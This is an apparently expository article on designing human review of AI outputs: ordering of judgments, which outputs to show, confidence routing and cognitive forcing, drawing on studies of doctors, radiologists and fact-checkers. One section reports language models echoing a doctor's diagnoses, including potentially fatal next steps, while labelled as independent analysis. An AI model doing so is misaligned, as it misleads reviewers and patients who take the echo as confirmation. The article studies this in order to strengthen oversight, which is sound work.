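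In a similar 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, participants read a defendant's profile and judged the risk that police would arrest the person again. Some saw an algorithm's recommendation at once, and others made a prediction first. The researchers detected no anchoring and no difference in accuracy. However, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards the New XAI* that participants who answered first in that experiment were 65% more likely to revise their answers than those who saw the recommendation first.

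*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calculates the score a perfectly rational person would get on the task in the 2021 experiment, and this score differed between the two conditions. Equal scores in the two groups therefore do not show that people used the algorithm's advice equally well.

Fogliato and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. None of these experiments found a large change in overall accuracy when people answered first, and their results differ on whether it changes how much people follow the AI. The tasks and participants also differed, so the order may matter only on some tasks.

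### Doctors who answered before or after a language model

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of the doctor's judgment and the AI's answer, using a language model. The 70 participants were American doctors, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

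The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to give their own answers first, with the help of ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In both groups it could produce a table that compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own, marked where they agreed and criticised each diagnosis. Two doctors graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

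Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% without AI and 82% after seeing its analysis. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, but 90% according to the abstract. The 3-point advantage for seeing the AI first could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

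The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (interval 1.1 to 16). This may be because the AI was better than the doctors on these cases, so its influence tended to help.

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, doctors who had answered first often improved their answers after seeing the AI's. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, so the AI sometimes made a doctor's answer worse. The trial's main scores don't separate out the cases that the AI got wrong, so they can't show whether doctors would catch more of its mistakes by answering first or by seeing its answer first.

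Doctors assigned to answer first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the doctors assigned to answer first failed to follow the instructions in at least one case, for instance by pasting the case into the AI without their own answers. When the researchers excluded those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

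Ninety-six percent of the doctors who saw the AI first and 95% of those who answered first said they would use the system in their daily work. So answering first doesn't always make people dislike the AI, as it seemed to in the veterinary experiment, although doctors who volunteer for a study of AI may already think well of it. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory and say its findings should be used to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

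### Blinding the AI to the human

In the group that answered first, doctors pasted the case and their own answers into the AI together. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but while running the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that it didn't seem to be doing this.

Everett and colleagues then compared 29 analyses from each group, matched by case, a comparison that Amoei and colleagues cite. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. The AI also listed all of the doctor's next steps in 52% of cases, against 24%. The comparison was small and not planned in advance, and the researchers used another language model to judge whether two diagnoses meant the same thing.

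Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same pattern in a larger test. They gave 21 versions of eight language models 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with a doctor's reasoning attached. The share of answers that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%, even though the models still had instructions to do their own analysis. When they repeated the test with GPT-4o on the data from the earlier trial, the share rose from 8% to 79%.

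The doctor's reasoning changed the models' answers whether the reasoning was right or wrong. When it included the correct diagnosis, all 21 versions became more likely to list that diagnosis, by 20 percentage points on average, although some of the increase was simple repetition. When the researchers wrote reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to list it, by 5 points on average and by 30 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated most of the harmful next steps in the misleading reasoning, including 78% of those that expert doctors had judged potentially fatal. Newer models tended to be less affected, and Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses hardly changed.

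This influence is hard to notice. A doctor who reads a matching diagnosis labeled as an independent analysis will reasonably take it as confirmation, but the AI may only have repeated what the doctor wrote.

Making a model less likely to change its answer doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Lopez and colleagues argued against the models' diagnoses. With more computation for reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a wrong argument 94% of the time, up from 54%. But when its diagnosis was wrong and the argument was right, it switched only 26% of the time, down from 86%.

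The system can instead send the AI only the case, in a new conversation, and store its answer before the reviewer starts work. The reviewer then records a judgment without seeing that answer. This keeps both first answers blind, and the reviewer doesn't have to wait for the AI. The case file may also need checking for other doctors' opinions, such as a referral letter that says "suspected pneumonia".

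Lopez and colleagues similarly advise getting the AI's diagnoses before entering your own if the model tends to agree with the user. But if the doctor also reads those diagnoses first, they can influence the doctor's judgment. Hiding the doctor's and the AI's answers from each other avoids this trade-off. If the reviewer must share an opinion, telling the AI that it is uncertain may help. Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement that the doctor wasn't confident recovered the accuracy that three models had lost to misleading reasoning.

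Some AI systems don't have this weakness. The veterinary experiment used a set of image classifiers whose only input was the X-ray, so the radiologist's opinion could not affect their output.

### Why people keep their first answer

The main weakness of the two-step workflow is that people may ignore the AI after committing to an answer. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists using this workflow judged 10,560 findings and changed their minds on 70, which Fogliato and colleagues put at about 5% of the cases where the radiologists' first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

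Many of the unchanged answers were wrong. The two-step radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and because each finding was a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two was right each time they differed. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists on 90%, a gap of 4 percentage points, so the AI alone was right on about 7.5% of findings and the radiologist alone on about 3.5%. Even allowing for rounding, the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

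Always switching to the AI's answer would have raised the radiologists' accuracy to 94%, but they would then have caught none of its mistakes. Ideally, a reviewer would switch when the AI is right and otherwise keep their own answer. The radiologists switched so rarely that the AI's answers could correct few of their mistakes.

Psychologists who study how people take advice call this tendency egocentric discounting: giving your own opinion more weight than an equally good adviser's. For numerical estimates, they measure it with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Suppose an accountant estimates a loss of £100,000, the AI says £200,000, and the accountant settles on £130,000. The weight of advice is 30,000 / 100,000, or 0.3. If the accountant and the AI are equally accurate and their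 errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging cancels part of each error. People typically give advice less weight than that.

On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer can't move part of the way toward the AI's answer, so discounting shows up as a low rate of switching. Drawing on psychology, Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may resist switching because they are reluctant to abandon work they have put effort into, find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting beliefs, and look for evidence that supports what they already think. They also cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues, who found that people regretted a decision more when they had reversed it, even if the reversal improved the outcome. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

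It may sometimes be reasonable for reviewers to discount the AI's answer. A reviewer who has examined an X-ray knows their own reasons in detail, but a red triangle doesn't explain why they should reconsider.

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial changed their answers much more readily, though they were also experts. Several differences might explain this. They received written criticism of each diagnosis and had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers. A list of possible diagnoses is also easier to improve than a yes-or-no answer, because adding an item doesn't mean admitting a mistake. No one has tested these explanations against each other.

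Fogliato and colleagues suggest ways to make people take disagreement with the AI seriously. The system could ask radiologists to write down a reason for rejecting a confident AI answer on a critical finding, or could require a second radiologist's opinion. They compare this to some child welfare hotlines, where staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report about a child whom an algorithm rates as high-risk. They propose these changes for the one-step workflow, but the changes would fit equally well in a two-step workflow, just after the radiologist sees the AI's answer.

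### When the order of presentation matters

Seeing the AI's answer first had the most effect on findings that were hard to judge or seemed less important. When the AI flagged a finding on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree, one-step radiologists reported it 73% of the time and two-step radiologists 64%. The groups barely differed on the remaining findings. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, one-step radiologists reported it 76% of the time and two-step radiologists 65%, but for critical findings the rates were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have put more effort into the critical findings. If so, recording a judgment first protects reviewers most on routine, ambiguous cases, where they are least likely to work out an answer unprompted.

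Whether reviewers record a judgment before or after seeing the AI's answer has little effect on overall accuracy when the AI is usually right, because the gains from following its correct answers make up for the extra mistakes when it is wrong. In the veterinary experiment, one-step radiologists were 2 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those figures held for other AI systems, the two-step workflow would give higher overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong on more than a third of cases.

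If the reviewer's final answer stands, every wrong answer they refuse to change becomes an error. If a second person settles disagreements with the AI, the error can be caught even if the reviewer doesn't change their mind. The system can compare the reviewer's locked first answer with the AI's and send the case to that person whenever the two answers differ. This also catches cases in which the reviewer was right at first and then gave in to the AI. In the veterinary experiment, such a rule would have sent roughly 12% of findings to a second radiologist.

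## Choosing which parts of the AI's output to show

The two-step workflow hides all of the AI's output and then reveals all of it, but a system can also reveal only part of it. A fact-checking AI might produce search results, quotes from web pages, a rationale, a verdict and a confidence score. A reviewer could read the quotes before making a judgment and never see the verdict.

### Ten versions of an AI fact-checker

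*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested these components in different combinations. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority judgment counted as correct.

The researchers then built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model Google has since replaced. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence for and against each one, and picks the most relevant quotes. It explains what the quotes imply and gives a verdict. Software checks that every quote matches the search results word for word.

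They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The most common verdict among the remaining runs became the AI's answer, and the share of those runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 30 out of 40 usable runs judged a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.75. Scores are well calibrated if verdicts with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time, and these scores came fairly close.

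The researchers recruited reviewers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and did not select them for fact-checking skill. The reviewers could search the web. Without the AI, they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly on average, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

The main comparison covers the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI did much worse on these, with an accuracy of 60.5%. Jain and colleagues divided reviewers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the AI, and eight saw different selections from its output. The tenth saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. All nine groups with AI help read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

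| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, rationale and verdict | 86% | about 45%* | 69.8% |

*Calculated from the other figures in the row.

Suppose one reviewer judged all 280 sentences, of which the AI got about 111 wrong. At these rates, the reviewer would judge 68 of those 111 correctly without help, 71 with the quotes, and 50 with the quotes, rationale and verdict. Of the 169 sentences that the AI got right, the reviewer would judge 121, 134 and 145 correctly in the same three conditions. Adding the rationale and verdict to the quotes therefore gives 11 more correct answers when the AI is right and 21 fewer when it is wrong.

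The evidence that the fuller display causes over-reliance is strong (p < 0.001), but the evidence that quotes raise overall accuracy is weaker (p = 0.023). Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If no display had any effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. The overall difference between the quotes and the fuller display could also be due to chance.

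### Search results and quoted evidence

Showing search results without selected quotes made almost no difference to reviewers' accuracy, which was 68.7% overall. Jain and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have ignored the results. But this group took longer per sentence than any other, so it seems more likely that they read the results and found little they could use.

Quotes can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may find the right passage and then misread it. One example output, on whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, quotes an adult requirement of 40 mg a day from one page and a content of 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries from another. A reviewer can compare those numbers without help from the AI.

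But a reviewer who sees the quotes isn't fully blind, because the AI chose them. If it had searched only for support, the quotes would favour one answer. Jain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers do better if they record an answer before seeing the quotes.

Links to sources are less useful than quotes because many people don't open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. It came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

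| What participants saw with the verdict | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links alone gave the best protection against wrong verdicts, but participants still accepted 68% of those verdicts. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When participants opened a link, they were right on 37.0% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any. They also spent about twice as long on the question. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

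Kim and colleagues used real and mostly accurate sources. Some participants said links made an answer more credible, so a system that invents its sources could make over-reliance worse. Quoting the relevant passage saves the reviewer a click, and software can check the quote against the source page.

### Rationales

A language model's rationale is an argument for its answer and may not describe how the model reached that answer. Kim and colleagues found in interviews that many people, especially those who knew little about language models, took such rationales as fairly faithful accounts of the model's process.

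In their experiment, an explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, the explanation would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Most current systems easily exceed that on ordinary questions. A designer who mainly wants reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes should still leave the explanation out.

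Earlier researchers often reported that explanations help people make decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%.

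Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The explanations for the reviews highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, they were short arguments that one of the researchers had written or adapted from a test preparation book.

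People who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence scored 89% on the beer reviews, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. When a human and an AI together score higher than either alone, the result is called complementarity. Adding explanations did not raise scores further in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong.

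On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes may have taught them to be sceptical.

They also tried adaptive explanations, which added an argument for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations prepared by a person still found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its verdict and confidence. Designers therefore can't use reviewers' satisfaction to decide whether to include a rationale.

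Explanations sometimes reveal the AI's mistakes. In one wrong answer from Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants' accuracy was 30.3% when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Designers can also show only part of an explanation and leave the reviewer to finish the reasoning, which the next section covers.

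### Verdicts and confidence scores

In the DeepMind experiment, when the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw only its verdict did somewhat worse than unassisted reviewers, but this could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw the verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse (p = 0.042). These results don't establish that adding the score made the verdict harmful, because the largest drop among the displays without a significant effect was almost the same size, with a p-value just above 0.05.

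Reviewers who saw a debate between two opposite verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but they had the lowest overall accuracy of any group, at 64.9%. The debate was twice as long as the next longest display, and reviewers may have given up on reading it. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides. Another option is to list candidate answers without confidence scores, which the section on testing review procedures covers.

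A confidence score should tell reviewers when to be sceptical. Bansal and colleagues' experiment found strong results for showing the verdict and confidence score together, but it can't separate their effects because no group saw the verdict without the score. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers had improved the scores' calibration, participants got immediate feedback, and those judging reviews earned a bonus if they beat the AI by enough.

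*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. The 192 participants saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the words the model was less sure of.

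None of these displays made people more accurate. Average accuracy was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, perhaps because most words in a wrong answer looked certain.

Participants checked the answer less when they saw a score for each step. The share of questions on which they opened a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. They also became less sure of their own answers. They seem to have used the scores as a substitute for checking, although the same model had produced both the scores and the answer.

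Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own estimates for whole answers and steps, but word probabilities for the shading. The groups may therefore have differed partly because of the type of score, not only the level of detail. The researchers also note that language models are often overconfident, so a better calibrated score might have helped more.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

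Jain and colleagues also tested a routing rule based on the AI's confidence. If the confidence was above 0.62, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise, several reviewers judged the sentence and the majority decided.

Under this rule, the AI decided 1,638 sentences and people decided the other 280. On those 280, the majority answer of unassisted reviewers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the reviewers' answers there raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When a later group of reviewers saw the search results and quotes, their majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280, and accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%.

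This result is another example of complementarity, even though the AI was much more accurate than the reviewers overall. Routing made it possible by finding the cases where people still did better. Reviewers who judged all 1,918 sentences did not beat the AI, even with AI help.

The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be due to the quotes alone. The researchers measured the unassisted reviewers in an earlier round and opened the later round to everyone who had taken part before, so the later reviewers may have done better because they had more practice.

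### Reviewers with more practice

Jain and colleagues ran another round with the same pool of reviewers and a new unassisted group. The unassisted reviewers were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Quotes no longer made a significant difference. With routing, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotes. Both groups worked in the same period, so this is a fairer test of the quotes than the earlier comparison.

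Showing everything, including the rationale, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). In the ten-group experiment, this display had helped about as much as it had hurt. As reviewers improve, an AI that is right on only 60.5% of these sentences can help them less, but its mistakes can still mislead them.

The researchers attribute the improvement to practice on this task and similar ones for other teams. But they had no comparison group of newcomers, and people who are good at fact-checking may be more likely to come back. Either way, a display that helps during a pilot may be useless or harmful a few months later, so a manager should occasionally have some reviewers work without it and compare the results.

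### Do explanations help when they make checking cheaper?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of being wrong. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people will often accept the AI's answer without checking it. If the explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, they will check. This could explain Bansal and colleagues' results, since following an argument about a logic question may be almost as hard as answering it.

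The study tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. In a large maze, following the line takes far less effort than finding the way out.

The highlighted path had no detectable effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50 squares). Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check and did no better than the verdict alone. In a small follow-up, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

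Some of the DeepMind results fit this account. Quotes save reviewers the work of finding the relevant passage, yet reviewers who saw quotes took longer than those who worked alone. The quotes may have led them to check sentences they would otherwise have guessed on. Hiding the verdict also removes the easiest option, which is to accept the AI's answer.

The results for rationales and bonuses fit less well. The AI's rationale connected each claim to the quotes, which should make checking easier still, but reviewers who saw it with the verdict missed more of the AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues also offered some reviewers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unassisted reviewers with the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), so it seems to have made them try harder, but it didn't reduce over-reliance among those who saw the rationale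 and verdict.

Differences in the bonuses may explain part of the disagreement. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid for each correct answer and let every participant experience both rates, while the DeepMind reviewers had to reach a target to earn a bonus, and most would have missed it on these hard sentences.

A more important difference may be how visible the AI's mistakes were. A line through a wall is obviously wrong, but a mistaken rationale about a fact can cite real quotes and read as smoothly as a correct one, so even a careful reviewer may miss the mistake. Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they are easy to read and look different when the AI is wrong. Designers can test whether reviewers can tell right rationales from wrong ones by giving them a sample of both.

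### Use confidence for routing and hide it from the reviewer

These results suggest that a system should use the AI's confidence to decide which cases need a person, but hide it from the reviewer. The reviewer would see the case, the search results and the quotes, but not the verdict, rationale or confidence. Calibrated confidence is useful for routing because a rule applies it the same way every time, but people who see it may check less.

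The main drawback is that no person sees the AI's confident mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes on the 1,918 sentences, about 125 of them with confidence above the 0.62 threshold. Those 125 make up about three quarters of the errors remaining in the best result, 91.3% accuracy.

Raising the threshold would send people more of these mistakes, but also many more sentences the AI got right. In the first round, routing to unassisted reviewers beat the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. A higher threshold makes sense only if missing a mistake is much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

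The benefit may also be smaller on new cases, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. Their confidence scores also required running the model 50 times per sentence. Asking a model once how sure it is takes much less computation, but if the model is overconfident, too few cases will reach a person.

Hiding the verdict lowers reviewers' accuracy when the AI is right. In the ten-group experiment, reviewers scored 86% on those sentences with the fuller display and 79.3% with quotes. If those effects stayed the same on other cases, the fuller display would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone did even better on those sentences. Hiding the verdict therefore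 makes the most sense for the uncertain cases that the routing rule sends to people.

Routing also reveals some of what the system hides, because a reviewer who knows the rule can infer that the AI was unsure about every case in the queue. Adding a random sample of cases where the AI was confident would make this inference less reliable and let people find some mistakes they would otherwise never see.

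## Using cognitive forcing to make reviewers think

Reviewers may not read carefully what they are shown. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, more than half the participants never opened a link to a source. Designers use cognitive forcing functions to make reviewers think before accepting the AI's answer. The system might ask reviewers for their own answer, delay showing the AI's answer for half a minute, or require them to answer a question about the AI's answer.

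### The idea's origin in medicine

Doctors used forcing functions before AI researchers did. Two common ones are checklists and the diagnostic time-out, a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis. A third requires the doctor to exclude an alternative diagnosis first. For instance, a doctor treating chest pain might have to rule out a torn aorta before giving drugs for a heart attack.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to decisions made with AI. They point out that wrong diagnoses very often come from biased reasoning rather than gaps in a doctor's knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about bias, but doctors then have to notice it in their own thinking. A forcing function intervenes at the moment of decision, and studies they cite found that this improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching did.

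Cognitive forcing rests on a two-process account of thinking. Fast thinking, or System 1, is automatic and relies on shortcuts. Analytical thinking, or System 2, is slow and takes effort, so people use it less. Fast thinking works well for most everyday decisions, and much of an expert's skill lies in recognising patterns quickly, but it leads to predictable mistakes. The review *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* adds that automatic processes can affect behaviour before deliberate thought begins, which makes them hard to correct at will. If so, telling reviewers to be careful will help less than changing the review procedure.

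Buçinca and colleagues think people avoid the effort of analysing each explanation an AI gives, although designers who add explanations usually assume people will do so. In their view, people decide how far to follow the AI from a general impression of its competence, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

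The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient on 75% of questions. On the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing something already low in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave four possible replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. A careful participant could therefore catch a mistake by noticing, for example, that the rice in the photograph was missing from the list.

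Participants answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface for each block. The first question in a block was for practice. The interfaces fell into three categories:

- **No AI:** Participants saw only the photograph and the lists.
- **Simple explanations:** The AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. One version also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- **Forcing:** Participants saw the same suggestion and explanation, but not immediately. In one version they had to click a button to see them. In another they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

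The researchers had a reason for each form of forcing. Unrequested advice can provoke resistance, so people might think harder about advice they had asked for. If the AI disagrees, someone who has already answered might wonder why. Someone waiting for the AI's answer might form a hypothesis and then check it against the explanation.

| Measure | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
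| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, AI right* | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

*Calculated from the two rows above.

When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing accepted its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people with simple explanations. They also found the right ingredient more than three times as often. Other mistakes were about equally common in both groups (26% and 27%), so the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer.

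Even so, people with forcing did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost because of the AI's mistakes.

Forcing also seems to have caused some under-reliance. When the AI was right, people with forcing found the right ingredient about 5 percentage points less often, which cancelled out most of the gain. If these effects held elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy at finding the ingredient only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing didn't improve overall performance, contrary to Buçinca and colleagues' prediction.

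The three forms did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that they work equally well, because each block contained only three questions on which the AI was wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that forcing reduced over-reliance by making the task harder. Participants' ratings give this little support. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the task's difficulty at 2.84 with forcing and 2.86 with simple explanations, although people may not judge their own effort accurately.

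### How people rated forcing

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the interfaces that helped them most. They cite research in which students learned more from demanding lessons but preferred easier ones and believed the easier ones had taught them more.

| Rating from 1 to 5 | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
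| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing and simple explanations differed significantly only in complexity. The claim that people dislike effective forcing comes mainly from correlations showing that people who trusted the AI more and wanted to use it more did worse on the questions it got wrong. But someone who trusts an AI will follow more of its mistakes with any interface, so these correlations don't show that forcing caused the dislike. The average ratings suggest that forcing slightly reduces acceptance.

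People's tolerance for this friction may also depend on the setting. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher named Riva, who expects professionals in medicine or law to accept it more readily than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems even when the extra effort improves their decisions.

### Who gained most

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split the participants at the median.

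When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already do better at such tasks and so might widen the gap between the groups.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gains differ by 6 points and the standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly 4 points on that difference. Both groups also improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at finding the right ingredient. People with a high need for cognition went from 8% to 29%, and the others went from 9% to 26%.

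Enjoying effortful thinking didn't protect people from over-reliance. With simple explanations, participants with a high need for cognition accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made mistakes of their own. With forcing, the high group's trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other group's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter forcing for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, since it might help them more and they might not object.

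Need for cognition also matters when a display hides the AI's verdict. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in this trait benefited more than others from seeing explanations without a recommendation.

### Partial explanations

A partial explanation gives some of the AI's reasoning and leaves the person to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments. In the first, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each connection has a length. In the second, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

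Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Leaving out part of the reasoning may have made people think, but it also removed information that could have revealed the mistake.

The choice of tasks probably matters. Anyone can check a proposed path by adding up the lengths, so a full explanation is easy to verify. On factual questions, where mistakes are harder to see, a partial explanation might do better than a full one, but these experiments don't test that.

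### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models often present a plan before they carry out a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on such plans with 214 participants. Each participant reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each piece, the AI supplied a plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had put an incorrect step in one plan, left a step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third.

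Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. They then answered an assumptions question, a what-if question, both or neither, before giving a final rating and written feedback. The assumptions question asked them to choose a step of the plan and infer what the AI must have assumed about the project. The what-if question asked them to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.

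The assumptions question reduced over-reliance most, without increasing reported mental effort. Asking both questions didn't help further and may have been worse. Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful.

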